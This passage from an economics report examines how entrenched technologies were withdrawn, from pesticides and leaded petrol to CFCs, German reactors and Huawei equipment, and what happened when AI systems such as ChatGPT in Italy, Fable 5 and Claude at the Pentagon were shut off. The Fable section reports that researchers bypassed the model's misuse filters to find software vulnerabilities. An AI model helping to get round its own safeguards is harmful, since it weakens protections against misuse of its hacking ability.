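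A later model by Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, suggests how choosing the wrong technology could have been an avoidable mistake. Each trial of a technology both improves it and shows how good it is. Individual buyers have little reason to pay for trials that mainly benefit later buyers, so they may settle on one design too soon. A government could pay for more trials at the start. For reactors, however, a government's military needs gave light-water designs their lead.

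### Chemical pesticides

In *Sprayed to Death*, Cowan and Gunby (1996) ask why farmers still relied on chemical pesticides when many specialists thought integrated pest management was better. Integrated pest management combines natural predators, resistant crops, careful timing and regular insect counts, and uses chemicals only when pests are numerous enough to justify them.

A farmer's sprayer is a minor investment. The bigger obstacle to giving up pesticides is that spraying kills the predators that would otherwise control pests. In the late 1880s, Californian citrus growers brought in an Australian ladybird that controlled cottony cushion scale, a citrus pest. When some growers began to use the insecticide DDT in the 1940s, it killed the ladybirds and the pest returned. Farmers who stop spraying may therefore suffer heavy crop damage until the predators recover, and chemicals drifting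 from a neighbour's field can prevent that recovery.

Suppose spraying is worth 10 a season to a farmer. Natural control would be worth only 4 in each of the first two seasons, then 12 a season once the predators are back. A farmer who switches loses 12 over the first two seasons and then gains 2 a season, so it takes another six seasons to break even. If the neighbours keep spraying and the predators never return, the farmer loses 6 every season.

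This cost of leaving does not come from money the farmer has already sunk. A hospital whose doctors have lost the skill of working without AI is in a similar position. The first farmer to stop also bears the cost, while the neighbours get part of the benefit.

Some growers did switch, usually because chemicals had stopped working. In the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar, had become resistant to the available insecticides by the end of the 1960s. Cotton growers turned to varieties they could harvest before the insects became too numerous, and sprayed much less. In the example, if resistance reduces the value of spraying from 10 to 3, switching is the better choice from the first season. Cowan and Gunby also describe citrus growing in Israel, where growers acted together, which helps with the problem of neighbours who spray.

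Whether choosing DDT was an avoidable mistake depends on when farmers chose it. When DDT was new, they could reasonably think it was a great improvement. Within a few years, scientists had found resistant insects and outbreaks of pests that predators had previously kept down. From then on, the cost of being the first to stop was a bigger problem than a lack of knowledge.

### Fossil fuels

The role of sunk investment is clearest in fossil energy. *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (Unruh, 2000) argues that power stations, pipelines, regulations and skills developed together and sustain one another. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) separates the effects of equipment, institutions and habits. For example, a coal-fired power station may last for decades, while its owners and workers press the government to protect it. Suburbs built for cars sustain demand for fuel even if people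 replace their cars every few years.

A power station's owner makes much the same calculation as the mill owner. Suppose electricity from a new coal-fired station costs 7 cents per unit, of which 3 cents pays for construction and 4 cents for fuel and other running costs. A wind farm that supplies electricity for 5 cents is cheaper than building a new coal station, but not cheaper than running an existing one. The owner will close the existing station only if wind power falls below 4 cents or a carbon tax adds more than 1 cent per unit to the cost of coal power. When the station needs to be rebuilt, wind is cheaper even without a tax.

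Researchers measure this effect worldwide by estimating "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if owners keep using it as they have in the past. *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews, 2010) put the total at 496 billion tonnes. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) put it at 658 billion. *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2018) had estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes and still have a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, or 580 billion for an even chance.

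Estimated committed emissions had therefore risen by about a third in less than a decade, even though old plants had closed. Owners were building new equipment faster than the existing stock was wearing out. AI companies are now doing the same with chips, though a chip may last only about four years, while a coal station can run for 40.

Owners can reduce these "committed" emissions by closing plants early or running them less. Tong and colleagues' estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how heavily owners use their equipment. The low end is about a third of the central estimate. The figures therefore show how much society would have to give up or replace early, but not that it is unable to do so.

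The early coal stations were at worst an honest mistake about the climate. That excuse is much weaker for the many stations that China and other countries built after 2000, when governments already knew the danger. Some of those countries had few affordable alternatives, however, and most of the harm from each station falls on people elsewhere. The stations were built partly because owners did not have to pay for that harm, and sunk costs then made the problem more expensive to correct.

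AI may now be prolonging this lock-in. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites reports that American electricity companies have postponed closing coal and gas plants, reopened others and ordered new gas plants to supply data centres. In the paper's model, a government first decides how much renewable power to provide, and an AI developer then decides how capable a system to build. If doubling a system's capability takes four times the energy but also makes it at least four times as valuable, the developer has a strong incentive to build the most capable system possible, even if it needs fossil power. Extra renewable power may then support more AI without replacing all the fossil fuel. If value grows more slowly than energy use, the developer is more sensitive to energy costs, and enough renewable power can displace fossil fuel entirely.

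If a coal plant stays open mainly to serve data centres, pausing AI would reduce its income and might force it to close. Closure would lower emissions, but the plant's owner would have a financial reason to join AI companies in opposing a pause.

### Changing technology and going without

Sunk investment was the main obstacle to switching only for fossil fuels, where it worked alongside political resistance. QWERTY depends on a skill that people could relearn, light water reactors won through a head start, and pesticides weakened the natural alternative. Economists chose these famous cases because the technology lasted, so they cannot show how often people build around a technology and then leave it without much trouble.

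In nearly all the lock-in cases, the choice was between one technology and another. Buyers in Arthur's model must choose either A or B. If a government banned A after a hundred people had adopted it, the next buyer would get a payoff of 4 from B instead of 20 from A, a loss of 16. If it banned both, the loss would be 20. The cases are therefore better evidence about replacing one AI model with another than about halting all AI, which would remove the substitutes as well.

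A general pause would also lack the market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. The makers of VHS spent money to win customers from Betamax because they expected to profit. Few companies can expect to profit from persuading insurers to use no AI, so such a pause would depend much more on governments.

A technology that has beaten its rivals can still be removed. Light water reactors displaced most other designs, yet Germany closed all its nuclear power stations. Refiners throughout the world eventually stopped adding lead to petrol for cars. The nearest parallel to a partial pause is the Texas cotton growers, who kept their insecticides but used less of them. They could cut back because they had another way to protect the crop, and they had a strong reason to try it once the insecticides were failing.

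## How were entrenched technologies withdrawn in the past?

Governments have removed several technologies after industries had been built around them. Well-documented cases are lead in American petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, nuclear power in Germany, and Chinese equipment in American telecoms networks. In each case, owners stood to lose money they had already invested, but the losses and how governments overcame resistance differed greatly.

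### Leaded petrol in the United States

American refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its octane, or resistance to burning too early in the engine. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) traces how the United States gave up leaded petrol.

Leaded petrol declined in the United States largely because of a new complementary investment, the catalytic converter. Car makers fitted converters from the 1975 model year to cut other pollutants, but lead destroys them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel and new cars to have a filler opening that accepted only an unleaded nozzle. From then on, demand for leaded fuel shrank as drivers scrapped old cars.

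An investment like this lowers the stopping threshold. Suppose the insurer has bought a fraud-detection tool that will bring benefits of 30 but cannot run alongside its AI claims system. Stopping the AI system is now worth 10 + 30 = 40 instead of 10, so the threshold falls from 90 to 60.

In November 1973, the agency also announced limits on the average amount of lead refiners could use, starting at 1.7 grams per gallon by mid-1975 and falling to 0.6 by mid-1978 (EPA, 1973). It then postponed the limits until October 1979 and set looser ones for small refineries, which made up about 60% of the total. The average covered all the petrol a refinery made, leaded and unleaded. A refinery that made equal amounts of each could put 1 gram in every leaded gallon and still meet a limit of 0.5, so refiners had a reason to make more unleaded petrol.

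In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the rules on lead in petrol, and at first most of the industry supported it. But several large refiners had already sunk money into the replacement, petrol with less lead, and they realised that strict rules would now hurt their smaller competitors more than themselves. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners who came to defend the rules had opposed regulation of lead since the 1920s. With new evidence of harm to health, the EPA tightened the limits in 1982.

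Small refiners still said they could not comply in time. Gersbach and Glazer describe how unprepared firms like these leave a regulator to choose between closing them and backing down. The EPA avoided that choice by letting refineries trade lead credits. The limit was now 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. If one refinery got down to 0.6, it could sell the difference to another of the same size, which could then use 1.6. Credits at first cost less than 1 cent a gram, so a small refinery that exceeded the limit by 0.5 grams per gallon on 10 million gallons would have paid less than $50,000.

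In March 1985, EPA (1985) announced a limit on lead in gasoline of 0.5 grams per gallon from July and 0.1 grams from the following January. To ease the change, it let refiners save credits. A refinery that used 0.3 grams per gallon late in 1985 could save 0.2 grams for each gallon and use them up to the end of 1987. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams, and by the middle of 1987, trades covered more than half of the lead they used.

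Trading also made the rules harder to enforce. Businesses that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol, mainly large service stations, counted as refineries and could sell credits. The agency had expected about 250 of them to send in reports, but about 600 did, and many of the reports were full of errors.

The EPA projected that the 0.1-gram limit would cost $608 million in 1986, in 1983 prices. It expected about $1.9 billion in benefits that year from healthier children, reductions in other pollutants, and lower maintenance and fuel costs, plus more than $5 billion from lower blood pressure. A complete ban followed in January 1996, 22 years after the first announcement, by which time refiners had removed nearly all the lead. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, and that drivers replacing their cars accounted for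 the rest.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and office buildings, and manufacturers used them to make foam and clean circuit boards. They also damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and they later tightened the limits. According to Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, a critical study of the policy, the United States limited production in 1994 and 1995 to a quarter of its 1986 level and ended it on 1 January 1996.

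Only a few companies made CFCs, and some of them stood to gain from a ban. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont, the dominant producer, helped shape the treaty in its own economic interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few others new and more profitable markets for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation.

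Owners of cooling equipment had less to gain. A chiller, the machine that cools a large building, lasts for decades, and its owner cannot simply fill it with a different refrigerant. Governments therefore stopped the production of CFCs but let owners keep their machines, under rules on servicing and disposal that reduced leaks. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* reports an industry figure that owners had converted or replaced only 45% of existing chillers by 2000. Many of the rest were probably still running on stored or recovered CFCs four years after production ended.

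Developing countries also got more time to comply. HPAC Engineering's *20 Years of the Montreal Protocol* reports that developed countries had phased out more than 99% of the chemicals the treaty controlled, while developing countries had cut CFCs by more than 72%.

The cost of phasing out CFCs was substantial but spread over many users. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated it at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide, in 1990 dollars. Some replacements turned out better than the originals, such as methods of making circuit boards that need no cleaning. Even so, a DuPont article from the 1990s, *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, called the economic costs high.

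Lieberman objects that the American government brought its deadline forward shortly before NASA admitted that a prediction about the ozone layer had been wrong. This is a fair criticism of the timing, but not of the phase-out itself. Some owners who switched from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) also faced a second change of equipment. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs, but governments were phasing them out too, on a slower timetable.

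### Nuclear power in Germany

Before 2011, nuclear power stations produced roughly a quarter of Germany's electricity. They were expensive to build but cheap to run. In a 2020 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha assume a running cost of about $10 per megawatt-hour, at a time when the average wholesale price was about $71. Because the building costs were already sunk, closing a working reactor meant giving up a large surplus.

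Germany's original plan to phase out nuclear power took account of this. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains that a 2002 law gave each nuclear power station a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. Owners could transfer these allowances to newer stations and had to close a station once its allowance ran out, but the law set no final date. In late 2010 a new government that wanted to use nuclear power for longer granted extra allowances worth an average of 12 more years.

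On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima power station in Japan. Within days the German government took eight older reactors offline, and they never restarted. That summer parliament cancelled the extra allowances and set closing dates for the other nine reactors, with the last due to close at the end of 2022. The last reactors closed in 2023.

The owners sued. In 2016 the court upheld the exit and the cancellation of the 12 extra years, for which it required no compensation. It found that parliament could respond to the public's changed view of the risk, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger. But it objected to the treatment of two groups of losses:

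- **Unused allowances from 2002:** two of the companies could not use theirs up before the new closing dates. The court noted that parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without delaying the final exit.
- **Investments made after the extension:** for just over three months, until 16 March 2011, owners had good reason to rely on the government's promise of longer lives for their reactors. Parliament had to make some provision for what they spent in that time.

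E.ON, one of the owners, said it had invested several hundred million euros to extend the lives of its reactors (statement carried in FluxEnergie, *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*). Unlike the house builders in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, E.ON invested because it believed the government, which then changed its policy.

In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay four companies a total of €2.4 billion for electricity and investment lost over its nuclear phase-out (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, received €1.425 billion, nearly 60% of the total. It had also taken Germany to international arbitration, reportedly for almost €4.7 billion (Greentech Media, *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes*). A German official said the companies settled for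 less than they had expected because Germany's energy industry had by then turned entirely to renewables.

The phase-out cost society much more than the €2.4 billion the government paid the reactors' owners in total. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power stations to estimate how much each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The 2020 version put this cost at $12 billion. Most of it comes from deaths caused by local air pollution, which the payments to owners did nothing to compensate.

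Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile. Estimates for such rare disasters are uncertain, and the estimated cost of the exit would be lower in years when wind and solar power replaced more of the lost output. But the evidence suggests closing the reactors before the coal-fired stations was a mistake. The expected harm from keeping the reactors open was probably too low to justify closing them, but the government closed them anyway. Large sunk investments had made the exit costly but not politically impossible, and more than 81% of German residents supported the exit in a 2015 survey.

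Germany's exit from nuclear power has since become hard to reverse. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted the exit but could not undo it, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). A parliamentary majority for reversing it would depend on a far-right party he refuses to work with. Operators have also removed the fuel and partly dismantled the last reactors. A restart would mean rebuilding large sections of them, Brussels Signal (2026) reports.

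Others still defend Germany's nuclear exit, including the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, who said that it had made the country much safer (German Environment Ministry, *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power*, 2026). Keeping some of the reactors in working order would have cost money and left some of the risk in place. It would also have let Germany restart them later, just as the insurer can restart its system if it suspends it instead of selling it.

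### Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks

Many small American telecoms companies had built their networks with equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. In 2020 the US government designated both makers as threats to national security, and Congress created a programme, known in the industry as "rip and replace", to pay smaller companies to remove and replace the equipment.

Congress set aside $1.9 billion before it knew the cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, later approved cost estimates totalling $4.98 billion, so the money covered 38%. In 2024 the commission was still asking Congress for the other $3.08 billion, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* (2024). Congress let it borrow that sum in December 2024, more than four years after the programme became law. The commission repaid the loan in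 September 2026 after an auction of radio frequencies raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

With full funding, most companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June, 53 of 126 projects (42%) were complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the other companies had received extensions. About 35% of those that sent updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller shares reported worker shortages, bad weather and permit delays.

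The final cost is still unknown. By the end of May 2026, the commission had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, less than a third of the estimated cost. More claims will follow as companies finish the work, and some report that prices have risen since they made their estimates. If the estimates are right, the programme will cost 2.6 times its original budget.

Huawei equipment stayed in the networks after being labeled a threat to national security. Small companies had to keep their customers connected while they replaced it, and many could not afford the replacement themselves. The supposed danger remained during the long wait for money. The government had dealt with CFCs through their manufacturers, but with Huawei that approach could only prevent further sales. Somebody still had to visit each site and take down the equipment already installed.

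### Comparing the four withdrawals

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs in the US | German reactors | Huawei and ZTE equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other ways to raise octane | Other refrigerants and methods | Coal, imports and renewables | Other makers' equipment |
| Rough life of the assets | Cars: ten years or more | Chillers: decades | Decades | About ten years |
| Notice | 22 years from first limits to ban | 8 years from treaty to end of production | None for eight reactors, 4 to 11 years for the rest | 1 year from full funding |
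| Compensation | None, but refiners could sell credits | None for owners | €2.4 billion | Up to $4.98 billion |
| Firms | About 250 refineries | A few producers, many users | Four companies | 126 projects at smaller companies |

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of each feature, but the costs are consistent with the earlier arithmetic about equipment that wears out. Drivers and building owners mostly changed technology when they needed a new car or chiller anyway. German reactors and Chinese network equipment still had useful years left, and those withdrawals were expensive for their size. A ban therefore destroys much less value if it takes effect when the equipment is due for replacement.

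Waiting for equipment to wear out also prolongs the harm. Without the limits on refineries, American lead use would not have fallen to its 1981 level until around 1987. Newell and Rogers estimate that the limits kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. Gradual withdrawal therefore suits harms that build up slowly, but is a poor answer to a danger that could cause a disaster next month.

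The number of firms seems to matter less than what they stand to gain. Germany had only four companies to deal with, and they fought the withdrawal for a decade, while some of the 250 American refineries ended up defending the rules. Large refiners and DuPont had products ready to replace the old ones. Having few producers does make a ban easier to enforce, because inspectors can watch a few chemical plants far more easily than millions of refrigerators. That would help with an AI model that only one company runs, but not with one that users have already downloaded.

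Compensation settled the dispute with owners in Germany and paid for the work in the American networks. It is less useful when the main losses fall on other people. The German companies accepted €2.4 billion, but nobody paid the people who breathed the extra coal smoke. If a government withdrew a medical AI system, paying the hospitals would likewise do little for patients who waited longer for a diagnosis.

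### The cases that are missing

These four withdrawals are well known because governments carried them out. Attempts that a government abandoned early, or never made because the cost looked too high, leave fewer records, so the four cases are weak evidence of how often withdrawal succeeds. Some well-known pauses, such as the 1970s moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, came before much investment, so they don't show whether a government can withdraw a technology despite sunk costs.

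In all four cases, people could also keep doing what the technology had let them do. Drivers still had petrol, offices still had air conditioning, and German homes still had electricity. Like the lock-in cases, these withdrawals are therefore better evidence about replacing one AI model than about halting all AI.

The lack of a substitute can delay a technology's withdrawal, as it has with leaded aviation fuel. Many small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded petrol, 30 years after the United States banned it for cars. The EPA formally found in 2023 that the lead from these aircraft endangers public health. Yet airports must by law keep supplying leaded fuel until there is a suitable alternative for all the aircraft that rely on it, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026).

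The aviation regulator, the FAA, is testing three unleaded fuels and aims to complete the switch to unleaded by 2030. But according to the FAA's latest plan, a fuel that every existing aircraft could use without modification is "not feasible", AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* reports. Small aircraft also have no equivalent of the catalytic converter, which gave car owners their own reason to stop buying leaded petrol.

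## What happened when AI systems already in use were withdrawn?

Most AI systems run on their supplier's computers, so the supplier can switch one off for every customer in an evening. Withdrawing most other technologies takes physical work, such as scrapping cars, dismantling reactors or taking equipment down from masts. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to switch off its chatbot ChatGPT there. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That year, the Pentagon also removed Claude, the model family that includes both, from its systems.

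If complementary investment makes AI harder to stop, these withdrawals should have caused more trouble where users had built more around the system. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and the model it shelved that year can't be used to test this, because customers had not yet built anything on what the company held back.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw in ChatGPT that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The Italian authority then decided that the company was breaking privacy law and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI cut off Italian internet addresses on 31 March, four months after ChatGPT opened to the public. It reopened the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

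Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues note in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that no press report had warned of the ban. Since nobody could prepare for it, economists have used it to estimate what people lose when an AI tool disappears. Most looked at GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because it records the time of every public action.

These studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same days in similar countries. Suppose the share of Italian programmers who did some work on a typical day fell from 24% before the ban to 23% during it, while the share in France fell from 24% to 21% as Easter approached. If Italy's share would also have fallen to 21% without the ban, then the ban raised it by 2 percentage points, even though fewer Italians worked than before.

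The first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban appeared within three weeks of the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

"Output" here means software releases, packaged versions that other people can download. On an average day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release, and the ban cut that number by about 12. The ban had no clear effect on other measures of these developers' work, or on any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

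The 50% figure is fragile. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main table contains 16 estimates of the ban's effect, for different measures, groups and days, and only this one is statistically significant. We would expect about one significant result among 16 estimates by chance alone. The margin of error is also very wide, from a fall of roughly 10% to a fall of roughly 90%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost the time looking for ways around the ban. After it began, Italians searched Google more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a network that hides a user's location, more.

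### Why the estimate changed

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the first paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and follows users for four working days after the ban. Its main measure is whether a user did any productive work on a given day, not only whether they published a release.

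On this measure, the ban had no clear effect overall. The exception was that Italian developers became about a third less likely to resolve an "issue" (a bug report or request filed with a project) on a given day.

The results also differed by experience, which Kreitmeir and Raschky measured by the age of a developer's GitHub account. Developers who had joined in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to do some work on the first two business days after the ban, and projects accepted more of their changes. The effect then shrank. Developers with older accounts produced about as much as before but resolved fewer issues.

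Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down by making mistakes that beginners could not spot. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also accept that it may simply have distracted beginners.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. They counted each person's new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes to shared projects. These fell 6.4% in Italy during the ban (margin of error about 2% to 10%). Among the newest quarter of accounts, they fell 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

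| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | First two business days, then three more | First four business days | All four weeks |
| Overall effect | Releases down about 50% for two days | No clear change, but fewer issues resolved | Output down 6.4% |
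| Newer accounts | No clear change | More output | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that the studies disagree because a few days are too short to show how a tool affects work that runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because their results were much the same when they looked only at the first week of the ban, which contains the four days in the 2024 study. Measuring the amount of work instead of whether someone worked at all does not explain the disagreement either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got a similar pattern from counts. The two teams used different comparison countries and drew the line between beginners and others at different points, and either choice might matter.

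They also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rival chatbots such as Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude did not until May 2024. Both teams agree that Copilot, which completes programmers' code, stayed available throughout.

Bonabi and colleagues checked whether Copilot had reduced the effect of the withdrawal by looking separately at projects in programming languages it fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. They treat the two figures as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if some developers had switched to Copilot.

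The ban therefore probably reduced Italian programmers' output by no more than a tenth, and possibly not at all. That is a small loss given that the tool was withdrawn overnight, but ChatGPT in early 2023 was poor at programming by present standards. People who now hand whole tasks to AI agents could lose more.

### What investors feared

Share prices of the more exposed companies fell by much more than these estimates of lost work would suggest. Bertomeu and colleagues ranked industries by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost around 9% of their value relative to the less exposed. Smaller and newer companies lost the most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

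Losing ChatGPT for a month cannot by itself explain a 9% fall in a company's value. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing an entire month's profit would lower its value by about 0.6%. Either other news moved these shares or investors feared something more lasting. Bertomeu and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the exposed companies' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. They suggest that investors had become less sure what privacy regulators would allow in future.

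On that reading, a brief withdrawal can reduce later investment in AI, because companies that have seen a government shut off one service have a reason to build less around the next. That would make a future withdrawal easier. Bertomeu and colleagues did not measure investment, so this is a guess.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

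### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has strong filters against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went to a small number of partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

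The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's filters and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company later tested other models, including some of its older ones, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, shutting off Fable removed little of the danger, because customers moved to models that could do the same.

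The shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the tests.

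Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for almost two years, so some of these promises extended existing practice. But Bove points out that the company, valued at $965 billion in May, had just filed to go public. Like the mining company that could not move its mine, Anthropic had a strong reason to accept the government's terms.

### What Fable's users lost

Few companies had built anything on Fable 5 in the three days before it was shut down. The research firm Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that many organisations had been testing the model but most had not yet connected it to their products, so the shutdown probably did them little harm. Forrester warned that a later suspension might come after companies had built more, and advised them to list every process that depends on a particular model and to test a replacement in advance.

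Users could also fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next strongest model, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to each proposed code change naming the model used. Before the shutdown, 82% of these developers' proposals named Fable. During the shutdown, fewer than 1% named Fable and 75% named Opus 4.8.

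Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Fable scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 scored 69%. Yet access to Fable raised the share of proposals that made it into a project within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers did not slow down either, averaging 4.8 proposals each per day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 after it ended.

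This measure could easily miss a real loss. Even before Fable's release, the developers got 93% of their proposals into a project within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, developers approved their own work 95% of the time, so the measure shows that a developer considered the work finished, but not how long it took or how good it was. Hua attributes the result to developers mostly giving AI tasks that the older model could already do. Someone who needed Fable for a harder problem would have noticed the difference.

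Only 27% of the developers' proposals named Fable in the two weeks after it returned. Perhaps few of them had missed it, but Fable had also become less attractive. It rejected harmless requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8, and after 7 July many subscribers had to pay extra for it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that subscribers got less free use than Anthropic had first offered.

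### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The American military had built much more around Claude. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model that the military allowed on its classified networks. The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose.

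In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The designation barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after a six-month phase-out.

Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. In a Reuters report in Air Force Times, a contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the process, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. According to the same report, the military kept using Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran after blacklisting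 Anthropic.

Some of this resistance came from the work that people would lose or have to redo. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons, was expected to be the hardest system to change. It used many prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software.

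Any replacement would also need a new security certificate. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. If Saunders was right, certification could have taken two to three times as long as the phase-out.

The change went faster than that. On 10 September, a week after the six months had run out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The department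 was now using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with some that anyone can download.

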